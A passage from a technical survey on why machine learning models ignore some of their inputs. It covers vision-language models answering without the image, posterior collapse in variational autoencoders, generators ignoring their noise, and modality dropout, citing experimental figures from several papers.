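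They propose removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without the picture. With three models, this removed 74% to 77% of three benchmarks. Some of those questions were removed because a model guessed correctly, since three models guessing independently among five options would remove 49%. On MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy with the pictures fell from 61.5% on all the questions to 15.4% on the remaining ones, which is lower than guessing would give. The filter keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong from the text alone, so the model may often have repeated its wrong answer when it had the picture.

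In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used a stricter criterion that is less sensitive to luck. They gave five models only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks, eight times each. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D (science diagrams) and 51.2% on MMMU (university-level questions). They then removed the 9,465 questions (40.7%) on which the five models averaged above 80% for yes/no questions or above 50% for others.

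Ahmed and colleagues gave five models 4,751 questions without the pictures. For 2,190 of the questions, or 46%, at least one model answered correctly. The figure was 61% for multiple-choice questions, but five models guessing independently would have reached 70%. Guessing rarely works on open-ended questions other than yes/no questions, and for those the figure was 17.5%.

Including the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The table shows five of the ten datasets, with accuracies averaged over the models.

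| Dataset | Without the picture | With the picture |
|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 12% | 89% |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 9% | 84% |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | 61% | 74% |
| MicroVQA (microscope images) | 57% | 60% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (expert medicine) | 41% | 43% |

A small gain from adding the picture doesn't prove that the picture contains little useful information. Ahmed and colleagues found an average gain of about one point on MedXpertQA-MM, but GPT-5.1 gained 22 points in Asadi and colleagues' test. Ahmed and colleagues limited most models to 128 tokens per answer, which left little room for reasoning about the images, whereas Asadi and colleagues used extended reasoning. GPT-5.5, one of the five models Ahmed and colleagues tested, returned nothing for 79% of the questions without pictures, so its results cover few questions.

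Other questions clearly require the picture. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, collected 540 pictures with their original questions from 21 benchmarks. Six open models with 11 billion parameters or fewer answered 40% to 69% of these questions correctly with the picture and only 5% to 9% without it. AI2D was one of the sources, so the choice of benchmarks may not fully explain the contrast with MMGist. The contrast may also arise because smaller models know less that would help them guess, and because a refusal to answer would presumably count as wrong.

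Singla and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new questions from the pictures alone. All eleven models they tested did worse on these than on the originals, and Phi-4 Multimodal fell from 49.8% to 10.0%. The drop is weaker evidence that the models had relied on text for the original questions, because the new questions were also harder. Human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of Gemini's own answers to them.

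### Neglecting a picture that is there

Researchers test for neglect by changing the part of a picture that determines the answer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* uses 197 pairs of pictures, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich edited to have three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the unedited pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the original answer for the edited picture too. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found the same tendency with optical illusions, where many models kept their answer after an edit changed the correct one.

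Models may also answer questions about an object from the rest of the scene. Lan and colleagues replaced an object in each picture with an unrelated one and asked whether the original object was there. Six models still answered yes in 27% to 63% of cases, compared with 93% to 99% before the replacement. A baseball field, for example, makes a glove likely even when no glove is visible. The models scored close to chance without a picture, so they were using the picture, but they often relied on its general content instead of the object.

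Zhang obtained a similar result by blurring only the region of the image that a question was about. The next-word probabilities stayed nearly the same in 40% to 97% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. When Zhang blurred the whole image for one model, the probabilities stayed nearly the same in only 6% of examples.

A model can react weakly to such a blur without being at fault, because the surroundings may be enough to answer the question. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of answers wrong in the fifth of examples where it reacted least to the blur and none wrong in the fifth where it reacted most. On another benchmark, it got 15% wrong in the fifth where it reacted least and 25% wrong in the fifth where it reacted most.

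### Where the visual information goes unused

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared vision-language models with their own vision encoders on tasks such as estimating depth and matching points between pictures. Reading the answer directly from the encoder's features worked much better than asking the full model, which often did little better than chance. The features remained usable throughout the full model, and tuning the prompt helped only slightly.

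*Hidden in plain sight* reports that fine-tuning the language model improved results more than fine-tuning the encoder or the projector, and concludes that the language model is the main bottleneck. This is plausible, but the language model is usually by far the largest part, so fine-tuning it may have helped more only because it has more parameters to adjust.

*Vision language models are blind* (2024) had found a similar gap on simple tasks, such as telling whether two circles overlap. A linear classifier trained for this task on the projector's output was right at least 99.58% of the time. The full models had not been trained specifically on the task, which may account for some of the difference.

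Language models may use visual information better when they can put it into words. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models do much better with things that have names than with things that don't, even when probes find enough information in the features for both. Teaching the models made-up names for new shapes closed much of the gap.

The visual evidence also seems to affect the answer late in the network. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* took Qwen2.5-VL-3B's internal state for an edited picture and inserted it while the model processed the unedited one. Insertions in the early and middle layers barely moved the answer towards the count in the edited picture. The effect more than tripled at layer 27 of 36, almost entirely in that layer's attention step.

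Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked inside two models for signs that they were answering as if the picture were absent. They removed the picture and labelled the original answer mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same response, and not mirage-like if it said that it needed the picture. To keep the wording from giving away the label, they paired slightly reworded versions of the same question that had produced opposite labels.

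Linear probes trained on these pairs identified the label 57% to 75% of the time from the main stream of activity between layers with the picture present, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on the change in activity caused by adding the picture reached 71% to 97%, but those figures are harder to interpret because the activity without the picture includes the model's statement that it can't see one, and that statement determined the label.

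Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that some mirages occur because the model answers from text alone, and others because it forms a false picture internally. Their evidence comes mainly from differences between benchmarks. In one set of radiology questions, nearly all the mirage-like answers were to questions that a person would need the picture to answer, and the wording made one of the models less confident in the correct answer on average. They present the distinction as a hypothesis because they haven't changed the model's internal activity to see whether its answers change. If they are right, removing questions with textual clues from the training data would help only with the first kind of mirage.

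### Teaching models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline when the picture doesn't support the question. Their method, TIDE, has two stages. The theory behind the first uses the advantage that a picture gives to an answer:

$$\mathcal{A}(v,q,a) = \log p(a\mid q,v) - \log p(a\mid q,\varnothing)$$

A contrastive loss is lower when the correct picture gives the correct answer a larger advantage than $K-1$ wrong pictures do. A model that ignores pictures gives them all the same advantage, so its loss is $\log K$, which is above the minimum whenever the picture matters. However, the second term of the advantage is the same for every picture and cancels, so this loss doesn't train the model to handle a blank one. Training with it left the mirage rate close to its original level.

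The first stage, as they ran it, trains the projector to match questions with their pictures and never uses the answers. This stage alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%.

Most of the improvement comes from the second stage, which pairs each question with its own picture, a blank one, a wrong one from the same domain (such as another X-ray) and a wrong one from a different domain. The model learns to answer only when given the correct picture and to decline otherwise. The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B using only the second stage, with different training examples.

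| Training examples | Mirages, blank picture | Mirages, wrong picture, same domain | Mirages, wrong picture, other domain | Correct pictures declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Correct pictures only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Correct and blank | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Correct pictures, plus unanswerable text questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

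Ordinary fine-tuning on correct pictures made mirages much more common. This may be partly because the training answers are very short and leave no room to mention a problem. Telling the original model to answer directly had a similar effect, raising its overall mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. The last row shows that training a model to refuse isn't enough unless the refusals depend on the picture.

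With both stages, mirage rates fell from 45–88% to 3–18% across 15 training runs on ten models. An automatic judge scored the responses, and a check against human labels suggests that it overcounted mirages both before and after training.

The main drawback is that the models decline some questions they should answer. Over four runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of questions declined when the correct picture was given rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8%, ranging from 3.5% to 25.0%. The worst case, a run on InternVL3-8B, had the lowest mirage rate of all. But when given the correct picture, it declined 44.3% of questions, and its accuracy was 35.9%, compared with 52.9% for the original model.

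A separate detector can block mirages without retraining the model. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah and Haque (2026) used a separate image-text encoder to measure how well each question matched its picture. Combining this measure with other signals lowered the mirage rates of 14 models from 57–75% to about 6–7%. Detectors also reject some valid pictures, and they can't improve an answer. In one of Ahmed and colleagues' comparisons, a trained model and the original model with a detector both had a mirage rate of 6.0%. The trained model answered 45.4% of the valid questions correctly, compared with 38.4% for the original model with the detector and 55.2% for the original model alone.

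Learning to decline to answer doesn't necessarily make a model better at using a valid picture. On HallusionBench, which tests whether answers depend on what the picture shows, TIDE scored 56.7% and the original model 56.2%, a difference within sampling error.

Training on edited pictures addresses neglect of the image more directly, as counterfactual pairs do for robot policies. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on pairs like the two ostriches, and the model's accuracy on the analysed examples rose from 11.6% to 65.2%. Singla and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model on their image-dependent questions, which improved its accuracy on all four kinds of rewritten question and on pictures from other sources. Higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the model relied less on text, since it may also have become better at reasoning.

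## Generative models that ignore their latent variables

Images, sounds and instructions are inputs that come with the data. Some generative models also have an input called a latent variable, which another part of the network produces during training, and they often ignore it. The best-known example is the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose latent variable should summarise each training example, for instance by recording the topic and style of a sentence.

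### How a variational autoencoder works

For each training example $x$, the encoder of a VAE outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each of several latent dimensions. The latent variable is a random draw, $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise, and the decoder has to reconstruct $x$ from it. After training, an engineer can generate new examples without the encoder by drawing $z$ from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, called the prior, which is usually a standard normal. Training maximises

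$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\left[\log p(x\mid z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\right)$$

Here $q(z\mid x)$ is the encoder's distribution over $z$, and $p(x\mid z)$ is the probability the decoder gives the example. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second term, the KL divergence, penalises the encoder for moving away from the prior. Each latent dimension contributes $\frac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-\log\sigma^2-1)$, which is zero only when $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015) explains that without this penalty the encoder would shrink $\sigma$ almost to zero and give each training example its own isolated code. A $z$ drawn from the prior would then usually fall between the codes. The whole expression is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, the log-probability the model gives the example.

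Averaged over the data, the penalty splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\right)\right] = I(X;Z) + \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z)\,\Vert\,p(z)\right)$$

The first part is the mutual information between the examples and $z$. The second is the mismatch between the prior and $q(z)$, the distribution of $z$ over the whole dataset. The mismatch can't be negative, so the penalty is at least one nat for every nat of information $z$ carries about the examples.

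### When ignoring the latent variable is optimal

In posterior collapse, the encoder outputs the prior for every example, so $z$ is noise and the decoder ignores it. Text models are especially prone to this. Their decoders usually predict each word from the previous words, and during training they see the correct previous words, so they can do well without $z$.

Suppose a decoder that predicts each word of a sentence from the previous words alone has a reconstruction error of 100 nats. Using $z$ reduces this error by 2 nats but adds a KL penalty of 3 nats. The objective is then −98 − 3 = −101, compared with −100 for ignoring $z$, so training favours ignoring $z$ even though it contains useful information. If the KL penalty were 1 nat, the objective would be −99 and training would favour using $z$.

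Bowman and colleagues report a real case much like this one. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, a plain language model needed 100 nats per sentence. Their VAE needed 99 nats for the words and 2 for $z$, or 101 in total. Getting the VAE to use $z$ even this much took special training techniques. Without them, the KL term fell to zero and the VAE performed like the plain language model.

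Ignoring a latent variable differs from ignoring an observed input mainly because a VAE's objective penalizes the use of $z$, while a classifier's loss has no such penalty for using a soundtrack. Ignoring $z$ may therefore give the best possible value of the VAE's objective. The information in $z$ also depends on what the encoder has learned, not only on the data.

If a decoder already models the data perfectly without $z$, using $z$ can at best leave the total loss unchanged. Using $z$ can lower the minimum average reconstruction loss from $H(X)$, the entropy of the data, to $H(X) - I(X;Z)$, but the KL term adds at least $I(X;Z)$, so the total is never below $H(X)$. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, likewise find that, with no limits on the encoder and decoder, the objective has many optima and collapse is one of them.

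Li and colleagues also give a condition for collapse in VAEs whose decoder adds Gaussian noise of a fixed variance to its predictions. Collapse occurs when this variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance of the data in their most variable direction. With a linear decoder, this happens because the model's variance in any direction is the noise variance plus whatever $z$ adds. If the noise alone varies more than the data in every direction, any contribution from $z$ makes the fit worse.

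In a test of this with a nonlinear VAE on synthetic data whose largest eigenvalue was 1, the KL term reached zero when the noise variance reached 1. The proof concerns the stability of the collapsed solution, so a flexible decoder might still have a better solution far from it. But if the noise variance is too high, a better training procedure may not help, and lowering the variance is the obvious remedy.

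### When the encoder lags behind

A VAE can also collapse when a better solution exists. He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, trace this to an encoder that learns too slowly. They start from another way of writing the same objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \log p(x) - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z\mid x)\right)$$

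The model posterior $p(z\mid x)$ follows from the prior and the decoder by Bayes' rule, and gives the values of $z$ that could have produced $x$. The encoder only has to match it. But the KL term also affects the decoder, pulling the model posterior towards the encoder's current output.

At the start of training, $z$ is almost unrelated to the examples under both the encoder's distribution and the model's true posterior. The decoder then begins to associate different values of $z$ with different examples, because this raises $\log p(x)$. If the encoder hasn't learned these associations yet, its output is still close to the prior, and the KL term pushes the decoder back towards ignoring $z$. Meanwhile, the decoder gets better at predicting words from previous words. Both distributions end up equal to the prior, where gradient descent makes no further progress.

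In a VAE, the encoder learns nothing useful while the decoder ignores $z$, and the decoder can't benefit from using $z$ until the encoder puts information in it. The late-fusion linear networks had a similar problem near their saddle points, where each layer of a stream could learn only if the other layer's weights weren't zero.

He et al. observed this sequence in a model with a single latent dimension, trained on synthetic text. For 500 examples, they compared the mean of the model's posterior with the mean of the encoder's distribution. The posterior means spread out first, while the encoder's means stayed close to zero. The model then gradually lost the connection between $z$ and the text.

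To fix this, they update the encoder repeatedly before each decoder update until the objective stops improving, which usually takes 30 to 100 updates. After each pass through the data, they measure the mutual information between $z$ and held-out examples. When the mutual information stops rising, usually within five passes, they return to ordinary training.

| Data | No latent variable | Ordinary VAE | VAE with extra encoder updates | KL, ordinary VAE | KL, extra updates | Training time |
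|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo text | 328.0 | 329.0 | 328.2 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 2.2 times |
| Yelp reviews | 358.1 | 358.3 | 356.9 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 3.7 times |
| Omniglot characters | 89.73 | 89.41 | 89.05 | 1.51 | 2.51 | 2.2 times |

The first three columns of numbers give the negative log-likelihood in nats, so lower is better. The extra updates changed neither the model nor the objective, which suggests that ordinary training had stopped at a poor local optimum. On Yahoo, however, the language model without a latent variable still scored slightly better than the VAE with extra updates. The VAE clearly beat it only when He and colleagues also used KL annealing, which brought the VAE's score to 326.7.

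The number of extra encoder updates affects the KL. In single runs on Yelp, the KL was only 1.1 nats with 10 encoder updates per decoder update, but 3.6 nats with 30.

### What the other remedies change

In **KL annealing**, Bowman and colleagues multiply the KL term by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the encoder can at first put information into $z$ without penalty. On the Penn Treebank, the KL rose sharply, fell as the weight increased and then slowly rose again. On Yahoo and Yelp, He and colleagues found that annealing alone still ended with a KL of zero.

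**Word dropout** weakens the decoder by replacing some of the previous words it sees with a placeholder, which is milder than hiding a whole observed stream. When Bowman and colleagues hid every previous word, the language model's loss rose from 100 to 135 nats. The VAE's loss was 125 nats, including 15 for $z$. The latent variable therefore reduced the rest of the loss by 25 nats and added 15, but the total was still much higher than the 100 nats of the language model that could see the previous words. Using a convolutional network as the decoder is another way to weaken it.

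**Free bits** removes the penalty for KL below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 3 nats, the objective in the earlier example would be −98 with $z$ and −100 without it, so training would favour using $z$. The actual bound on the likelihood with $z$ would still be −101.

**A batch-normalised encoder** makes complete collapse impossible. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away*, rescale the encoder's means within each batch, so that every latent dimension has a fixed variance $\gamma^2$ and a learned average $\beta$. With $n$ dimensions, the average KL is then at least

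$$\frac{n(\gamma^2+\beta^2)}{2}$$

For 32 dimensions and $\gamma=0.6$, the KL term is at least 5.8 nats, and the measured value on Yahoo was 6.2. The loss includes this penalty whether or not the decoder uses $z$, so using $z$ adds little to it.

The next table compares these methods on the same two text datasets. Again, lower likelihood scores are better.

| Method | Yahoo score | Yahoo KL | Yelp score | Yelp KL |
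|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no latent variable | 328.0 | none | 358.1 | none |
| KL annealing | 328.6 | 0.0 | 357.9 | 0.0 |
| KL weight fixed at 0.4 | 328.7 | 6.3 | 358.2 | 4.2 |
| Convolutional decoder | at most 332.1 | 10.0 | at most 359.1 | 7.6 |
| Free bits, threshold 4 | 331.0 | 4.1 | 359.2 | 4.0 |
| Free bits, threshold 4, pretrained encoder | 326.2 | 8.1 | 356.0 | 7.6 |
| Extra encoder updates and annealing | 326.7 | 5.7 | 355.9 | 3.8 |
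| Batch-normalised encoder, $\gamma=0.6$ | 326.7 | 6.2 | 356.5 | 6.5 |

The language model's scores come from He and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues give the language model a score of 351.1 on Yelp, which would put it ahead of every VAE. Free bits did much better with a pretrained encoder, which fits the explanation that a lagging encoder causes collapse. Of the successful methods, batch normalisation added the least training time, only 2% to 4%.

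Even the best methods beat the language model by only about two nats out of more than 300. The benefit is clearer when $z$ is used as a summary of the text. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the encoder's means to recognise the sentiment of Yelp reviews. Trained on 100 labelled examples, the classifier reached 88.8% accuracy with the batch-normalised encoder, 80.9% with extra encoder updates and 66.1% with an ordinary VAE. With 10,000 labels, the ordinary VAE reached 94.5% and the batch-normalised one 95.4%.

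A positive KL doesn't prove that $z$ contains information about the input, because the KL also includes the mismatch between the prior and the encoder's distribution of $z$ over all examples. Zhu and colleagues tested δ-VAE, which restricts the encoder's outputs to guarantee a minimum KL. On the Yahoo dataset, the KL was 3.2 nats, but the mutual information between $z$ and the text was 0.0. Like a probe, mutual information measures only what the encoder put into $z$. Shuffling $z$ across examples would test whether the decoder uses it.

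### Recent remedies

*λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) studies collapse one latent dimension at a time. As $\sigma$ approaches 1, the gradient of the KL term shrinks roughly in proportion to $1-\sigma$. If the reconstruction gradient shrinks faster than that, the KL term dominates and the dimension collapses. This resembles gradient starvation, although Demisse assumes the rate at which the reconstruction gradient shrinks instead of deriving it.

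The proposed remedy reduces the noise in the decoder's input without increasing the KL term to match. The sampling noise becomes $\sigma^\lambda\epsilon$, with $\lambda$ above 1, while the KL term still uses $\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $\lambda=2$, the decoder receives noise with standard deviation 0.25. The noise part of the KL is 0.32 nats, but it would be 0.92 if it were computed from the noise the decoder receives. The objective is then no longer a guaranteed lower bound on the likelihood, so scores computed from it aren't directly comparable with an ordinary VAE's.

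One of Demisse's experiments shows that two models can score similarly even when one has collapsed far more than the other. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with a decoder that predicts each pixel from earlier ones, the ordinary VAE scored 3.518 bits per dimension and λ-VAE scored 3.494. In the ordinary VAE, 378 of the 512 latent dimensions had collapsed, compared with none in λ-VAE. λ-VAE's decoder was also about six times as sensitive to $z$.

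Stronger settings can make new samples worse because the values of $z$ seen in training move away from the prior. On Omniglot, the setting with the sharpest reconstructions produced poor samples, but a milder one gave better reconstructions and samples than the ordinary VAE.

*Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (Song, Kim and Lee, 2025) defines collapse for individual data points and adds a loss for reconstructing the latent variable. This loss avoids the restrictions on network architecture imposed by earlier methods that guarantee an identifiable latent variable.

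In *The Free Transformer*, Fleuret (2025) adds latent variables to language models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. During training, an encoder that processes the whole text supplies a latent value for each token. When the model writes new text, it uses random values instead. The free bits method lets each value carry a set amount of information without a penalty.

A small experiment shows the effect of this threshold. Each training sequence had 64 characters, with one letter repeated eight times at a random position and occasional exclamation marks as noise. Specifying the position takes about 6 bits, and the noise about 22 more.

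| Threshold per token | Approximate total | What the latent variable encoded |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 bit | 1 bit | Almost nothing |
| 1/8 bit | 8 bits | The position |
| 1 bit | 64 bits | The position and the noise |
| 8 bits | 512 bits | The whole sequence, so generation failed |

The last row shows the opposite of collapse. The decoder learned to copy the answer from $z$, which is useless when $z$ is random. The same thing happened in both language models at 4 bits per token. The larger model's average prediction error was about 2.6 bits per token, so 4 bits were enough to reveal the next token.

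With half a bit per token, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens improved from 59.2% to 62.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 26.8% to 29.9% on a programming test. Most reading and common-sense scores hardly changed. The encoder added about 3% to the computation.

### Generators that ignore their noise

When a conditional generator ignores its latent variable, its outputs lack variety. Zhu and colleagues trained a VAE to generate replies in telephone conversations, given the conversation so far. The ordinary version had a KL of only 0.15 nats, and in one example all three of its sampled replies were "yeah". It still scored higher than the batch-normalised version (10.23 against 8.64) on BLEU, which measures overlap with the real reply, so a safe, common reply can do well.

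The same problem appeared in pix2pix, a system that turns one kind of picture into another, such as a sketch into a photograph. In *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) first gave the generator $G$ both the input picture $x$ and random noise $z$, but it learned to ignore the noise. They then made dropout inside the generator the only source of randomness and kept it on at test time, but the outputs still varied little.

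The training objective was

$$\min_G\max_D\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{cGAN}}(G,D) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert y - G(x,z)\rVert_1\right]$$

The first term trains a second network $D$, the discriminator, to distinguish real pairs of pictures from generated ones, and trains the generator to make $D$ classify generated pairs as real. The second term, weighted by $\lambda = 100$, is the absolute difference between the generated picture and the real photograph $y$.

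The second term discourages variety. Suppose 60% of the handbags matching a sketch are brown and 40% are black, and a wrong colour counts as an error of 1. Always choosing brown gives an average error of 0.4, while choosing colours at random in the same proportions gives 0.48. The first term could penalise a generator that never produces black handbags, because the discriminator could then recognise any black handbag as real. But the discriminator classifies one pair at a time, and the data often contain only one photograph for each sketch, so this penalty may be weak. *Toward Multimodal Image-to-Image Translation* (2017) concludes that the generator has little incentive to use the noise.

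Unlike a VAE's latent variable, this noise incurs no KL penalty. But it is drawn independently of the correct photograph and contains no information about it, so a model trained only to predict that photograph can ignore the noise without becoming less accurate.

Isola and colleagues also found that a generator can ignore its observed input if the objective doesn't penalize a mismatch between input and output. When they trained without the second term and gave the discriminator only the output, the generator produced nearly the same picture for every input. On street scenes, a separate network that labels objects recovered the correct label for 22% of the pixels, compared with 57% when the discriminator also received the input. Restoring the second term while keeping the output-only discriminator raised the 22% to 64%, because that term compares each output with the photograph that belongs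 to its input.

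## Hiding inputs during training

Word dropout makes a text decoder rely more on its latent variable by hiding some of the previous words. Modality dropout applies the same idea to whole input streams, removing a stream from some training examples so the network has to predict the answer from what is left.

### The algorithm

For the video-and-sound classifier, each training step has three parts:

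1. For each clip, choose at random whether to keep both streams, only the frames or only the soundtrack.
2. Replace the hidden stream with a placeholder, such as zeros.
3. Compute the usual loss against the clip's label and update the network.

*Training Strategies for Modality Dropout Resilient Multi-Modal Target Speaker Extraction* (2025) describes a network that isolates one person's voice from a mixture, using an audio clue and a video clue. During training, each of the three choices has a probability of one third.

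Over many steps, this procedure minimises a weighted sum of losses:

$$\bar L = \sum_S P(S)\,L_S$$

$S$ is the set of visible streams, $P(S)$ is how often training uses that set, and $L_S$ is the average loss when the network sees only those streams. Ordinary training always uses the full set.

Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *ModDrop*, for a network that recognised gestures from video of each hand, body pose and sound. They wanted to minimise the loss for every combination of streams, but the number of combinations doubles with each added stream. They therefore sampled combinations by hiding each stream with 10% probability.

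| Missing at test time | Accuracy without ModDrop | Accuracy with ModDrop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Sound | 84.1% | 92.6% |
| Video of both hands | 53.1% | 73.3% |
| Body pose | 38.4% | 92.8% |

ModDrop made the network much more robust to missing streams, partly because the network had already seen zeroed inputs in training, but it hardly changed accuracy on complete inputs. Training each stream's part of the network separately beforehand raised that accuracy more, from 93.3% to 96.3%. Because the encoders were already good when ModDrop began, this experiment doesn't show whether hiding inputs can improve an encoder that joint training has left undertrained.

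### Why hiding one stream helps another

The two-class error-signal calculation suggests that it can. If stream A alone gives a margin of 5, stream B's error signal is only 0.0067. Now suppose that training hides A in 20% of examples. If B is still untrained and the placeholder favours neither class, the margin in those examples is 0 and the error signal is 0.5. The average becomes

$$0.8\times 0.0067 + 0.2\times 0.5 \approx 0.105$$

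which is about 16 times larger. The boost shrinks as B learns. Once B alone gives a margin of 2, the average is about 0.025.

Hiding A also encourages the network to learn from B even when B only duplicates A, because B is the only source of that information while A is hidden. This doesn't improve predictions on complete data, but it helps if A later fails.

Neverova and colleagues derived an approximation for a one-layer network. With two streams, each kept with probability $p$, the average loss is roughly

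$$\tilde L \approx p\,L - 2p(1-p)\,\sigma'(s)\,s_A s_B$$

where $L$ is the loss with both streams present, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the streams' contributions to the score $s$, and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the sigmoid function that turns the score into a probability. For a total score of 5, the product $s_As_B$ is 0 if A supplies all of it and 6.25 if each stream supplies half. Modality dropout therefore favours networks in which each stream supports the answer separately.

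Hiding inputs during training can make predictions on complete inputs worse. Suppose both streams carry the same clue, which is right 80% of the time. When only one stream is visible, the ideal score is 1.39, which corresponds to 80% confidence. In a late-fusion classifier that adds the streams' scores, two such streams give 2.77, or 94% confidence. Training therefore settles on scores that are too low for one stream and too high for both. A network with more layers after the fusion can avoid this if it can detect when a stream is missing.

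### Which stream to hide, and how often

Hiding the wrong stream doesn't help. Hiding B instead of A in 20% of the examples above would reduce B's average error signal from 0.0067 to 0.0054. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *BALM* that when data has missing inputs, an encoder's gradient shrinks in proportion to how often its stream is absent. But in this example, hiding both streams equally often works almost as well as hiding only A. With A hidden in 20% of examples and B in a different 20%, B's average error signal is still 0.104.

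*On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2024) hides only the stronger stream, at a rate that changes during training. It compares the average probability that each stream's own part of the score gives to the correct class. If the ratio $\rho$ between the stronger and weaker stream is above 1, the stronger one is hidden with probability

$$q = q_{\text{base}}\,\bigl(1+\lambda\tanh(\rho-1)\bigr)$$

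where $q_{\text{base}}$ and $\lambda$ are settings. With $q_{\text{base}}=0.3$, $\lambda=0.5$ and a ratio of 2, the rate is 41%. Compared with plain late fusion, this raised accuracy from 66.9% to 75.1% on CREMA-D, from 63.0% to 67.0% on a set of videos of actions with distinctive sounds, and from 52.7% to 54.1% on VGGSound.

Modality dropout at a fixed rate may capture much of the benefit of an adaptive rate. *Modality-Balanced Collaborative Distillation for Multi-Modal Domain Generalization* (2025) reports average accuracies of 57.4% without modality dropout, 58.9% with a fixed rate of 50% and 59.5% with an adaptive rate. The fixed rate did better than the adaptive one in one of the three test settings.

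Hiding inputs more often during training can lower accuracy on complete inputs. *AffectVerse* (2026), a model for recognising emotions, scored highest on complete inputs when training never hid any. Hiding inputs at a rate of 15% lowered that score by 0.57% and reduced the drop in score from missing inputs by 63%. At 30%, missing inputs hardly affected the score, but the score on complete inputs was 1.95% lower.

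The benefit of modality dropout is uncertain on small datasets. In *When More Modalities Hurt* (2026), a network diagnosed vehicle engines from written descriptions and fault codes. It reached 68.8% with modality dropout, compared with 65.3% for a network given only the text, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.21). Adding sensor readings gave 67.9%.

*BalanceBenchmark* tested 17 methods for making networks rely on their inputs more equally, including two that hide features of the dominant input, and found that greater balance didn't guarantee better performance.

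### What to put in the gap

Zeros are the simplest placeholder for a missing stream, and an engineer can skip that stream's encoder. But a network may treat zeros as a real signal. *Handling and Interpreting Missing Modalities in Patient Clinical Trajectories* (2026) instead uses a learned vector for each stream to signal that it is absent. *Robust Multimodal Learning via Cross-Modal Proxy Tokens* (2025) keeps simple placeholders but adds features that the network estimates from the remaining stream. These estimates can recover only the information that both streams share.

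Gu, Saito and Ma (2025) tested several of these choices on chest scans and tables of patient data in *Learning Contrastive Multimodal Fusion with Improved Modality Dropout*. They compared replacing hidden inputs with zeros to replacing them with learned vectors, and hiding inputs at random to training on every combination of inputs at each step. On three diagnosis and prediction tasks, no version changed performance on complete inputs by more than 0.01, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But their encoders were frozen, so modality dropout could improve only how the network combined the features.

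### Blurring the camera so that a robot uses touch

Training can also degrade a dominant input without removing it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *FACTR* for robot arms that receive camera images and measurements of the force on their joints. Force is informative when the arm touches something, but it stays near zero for much of each demonstration, so policies tend to rely on the images.

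Their method blurs the images heavily at first and gradually sharpens them. In the simplest schedule, the width of the blur at step $n$ of $N$ is

$$\sigma_n = \sigma_0\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)$$

With enough blur, all images look almost the same, so the network has to rely on the force readings to choose a movement. As the images sharpen, it can learn to use visual detail as well. The blur can be applied to the pixels or to the image features.

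The four tasks were lifting a box with two arms, tipping an object upright, moving soft fruit and rolling dough. With objects from the demonstrations, the policies performed similarly on most tasks. With new objects, the policies averaged 21.3% success with images alone, 61.2% with images and force, and 87.5% with images and force plus the blur. When the researchers knocked a new box out of the robot's grip, the three policies lifted it again in 4, 16 and 27 of 30 trials, respectively.

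Gradually sharpening the images seems to help. On the tipping task, policies trained with constant blur or downsampling succeeded in 64 of 100 trials in total, while those trained with decreasing amounts succeeded in 304 of 400 (76%). Liu and colleagues suggest that a policy trained only on blurred images can't make good use of sharp ones.

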